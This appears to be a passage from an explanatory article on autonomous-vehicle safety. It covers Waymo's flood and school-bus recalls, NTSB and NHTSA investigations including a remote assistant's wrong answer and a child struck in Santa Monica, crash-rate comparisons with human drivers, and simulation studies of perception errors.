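In the two remaining Waymo recalls, the stated fault was not recognition. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. On faster roads, the software could slow for such water without stopping.

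Slowing down when a detection is uncertain is sensible because it gives the sensors more time. It helps less with water, because cameras and lidar generally can't measure its depth, however long they have. On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. After its taxi drove into smoke, Zoox took a similar first step and kept its cars away from active fires.

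The school-bus failures began with a software change. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The two rules came into conflict as follows:

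1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other vehicles intended to do. An August 2025 release had changed how it made these predictions.
3. It determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The car had to recognise the bus for any of this to happen. Mistaking it for an ordinary lorry would have caused a different failure. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. By 17 November 2025, it had updated every affected car so that remaining stopped for a school bus took precedence.

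The software conflict may not explain the case that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. A letter from NHTSA to Waymo describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the other side of the bus, so the bus may have hidden the arm from the car at first.

### The recall query of November 2026

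Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

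On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The public version does not show the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

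Without that total, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query was made nearly 51 weeks after completion. If incidents had continued at a constant rate, about 86% would have come after the update. The update did not end the problem, but a majority of incidents could have come after it even if they had become much rarer.

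Waymo says in its defence that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That may indicate a real improvement, but citations are only a rough count of incidents because someone has to record the violation and issue a penalty.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

A person caused at least one of the later failures. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's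 stop arms were still extended.

The fault that Waymo had repaired in November doesn't explain this case, because the car had stopped correctly and its software had identified the right possibility. The NTSB has not yet said why the worker gave the wrong answer, what images the worker saw or how long they had to look. Its preliminary report also doesn't explain why the software accepted the answer even though the car's cameras had a view of the bus.

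Five passenger vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Four went past while the Waymo car was still waiting, and the fifth followed it past the bus.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added a case from 25 March. The one documented wrong answer from a remote worker shows that a driverless car can still depend on the perception of a person who may be in another state and know the scene only from what the car transmits. It doesn't show how often remote workers contributed to the other incidents.

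### A child between stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting her, and she had minor injuries.

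No detector can pick up a child hidden from the car's sensors. If she came into view 1.5 metres from the car's path, running towards it at 3 metres a second, the car would have had half a second to react before she entered its path.

- At 17 mph, it covers 3.8 metres in half a second and needs 4.1 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s² with no delay.
- At 10 mph, it covers 2.2 metres in that time and needs only 1.4 metres to stop.

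With these assumed distances, the car could not have stopped in time from 17 mph even with perfect perception, but from 10 mph it could have if it had reacted within about 0.2 seconds. The main question is therefore whether it should have been going more slowly, and NHTSA opened an investigation into this five days later (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver would take these as signs that a child might run out, but software can detect all of them and still choose a speed that suits an empty street.

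NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. Unlike the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, it stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

### Crashes per mile

Recalls describe failures but not how common they are. Judging that requires the number of crashes per mile and a comparison with people driving in similar conditions.

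When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company compiled the figure itself. It is a reduction of about 92%, the same as Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano had published in a journal earlier in 2025, based on 56.7 million driverless miles.

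In 2024, the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims. Insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately, but Waymo employees took part in this study too, so it was not fully independent.

Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers is difficult. People often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to, so a simple count would make Waymo look worse than it is. On the other hand, Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and can keep them off roads that might flood. Many of its cars, including those in the Austin and Santa Monica incidents, also have no occupants to injure, whereas every human-driven car has at least one. Comparing only crashes that injure pedestrians avoids this last problem, so it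 is one of the fairer comparisons.

Deaths are too rare to settle the matter quickly. Americans die on the road at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to a federal document that Government Technology quotes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 30% chance of causing no deaths over that distance:

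probability of no deaths = exp(−1.2) = 0.30

The fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more frequent.

Crash rates also leave out many of the failures in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and its filing on construction zones mentions none. A fleet could therefore pass hundreds of stopped school buses without raising its crash rate, as long as none of its cars hit a child.

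### How much is due to perception?

NHTSA's crash reports can't be used to work out what driverless cars failed to recognise, or how often. The form has fields for details such as the type of road, the light, the speed and the damage, but companies don't have to state what the perception system had detected. They may mention it in the short account of the crash. Nascimento and colleagues studied the reports from 2021 to 2025 and found that intersections were among the most common crash settings. They used this finding only to choose a scene for their simulations, because the counts don't account for how much the cars drove on each type of road.

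Recall filings give more detail about causes, but they still leave perception's share uncertain. Of the 21 collisions in the table above, the perception system clearly contributed to one, with the utility pole. It may also have contributed to the 16 with chains and gates, which Waymo attributes to either detection or the response to it. Wrong predictions or another driver caused the other four, which were the two with the towed pickup and Cruise's two. Perception therefore contributed to between 5% and 81% of these collisions. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because a company files a recall only when it finds a defect.

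The share of disengagements that companies attribute to perception is a poor measure of how often their cars fail to recognise something. California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report each disengagement, meaning each time the system or the safety driver ended automated driving because of a failure or a safety concern. The companies give a reason each time, and some have used categories such as "perception discrepancy", which one could count to calculate the share.

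The number of disengagements depends heavily on the safety driver's instructions. If two companies used identical software, but one told its drivers to take over whenever they felt unsure and the other only when a crash seemed likely, the first might log ten times as many disengagements. Companies also describe the cause of each disengagement in their own words. If a car fails to detect a cyclist and drifts towards them, one engineer might record a perception error and another an unwanted manoeuvre.

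Safety drivers also notice only errors that affect the driving. A car that misses a pedestrian on the pavement usually still drives correctly, so nobody intervenes. A fully driverless car has no one on board to take over. The Waymo car in Austin requested and received help, which a log of disengagements would record differently, if at all.

### Which errors lead to collisions

Simulations avoid the problem of assigning blame afterwards, because researchers know which error they introduced. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulated junction crossing, five of the six kinds of error, including missed and phantom vehicles, significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, misjudged distance, did not.

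The exception may depend on how the researchers defined the error. They replaced each vehicle's true distance from the junction, d, with

d′ = d × (1 + u)

where u is a random number between −1 and 1 that stays the same throughout a run. If u is 0.5, a vehicle 100 metres from the junction appears to be 150 metres away, but one at 10 metres appears to be at 15. The error shrinks from 50 metres to 5 as the vehicle approaches, so the car gets better information just when it matters most. In half of the runs, the error also makes traffic seem closer than it is. A real sensor that was always wrong by 10 metres might be more dangerous.

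None of the six errors was a wrong label. All the other road users were vehicles, and the software that controlled the car used only their positions. The results therefore can't show how much it matters if a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, or gives a pole a low damage score. The experiment also left out prediction errors like those that caused the crashes with the bus and the towed pickup.

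The blind regions are the closest match to the hidden people in San Francisco and Santa Monica. The researchers blocked a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide on the side traffic was coming from, and removed any vehicle inside it from the data sent to the driving software. The software could not distinguish a blocked view from an empty road. NHTSA has a similar concern about Teslas, which often failed to recognise in time that glare or fog had left them unable to see. A car that recorded which areas its sensors could not reach would at least have a basis for slowing down.
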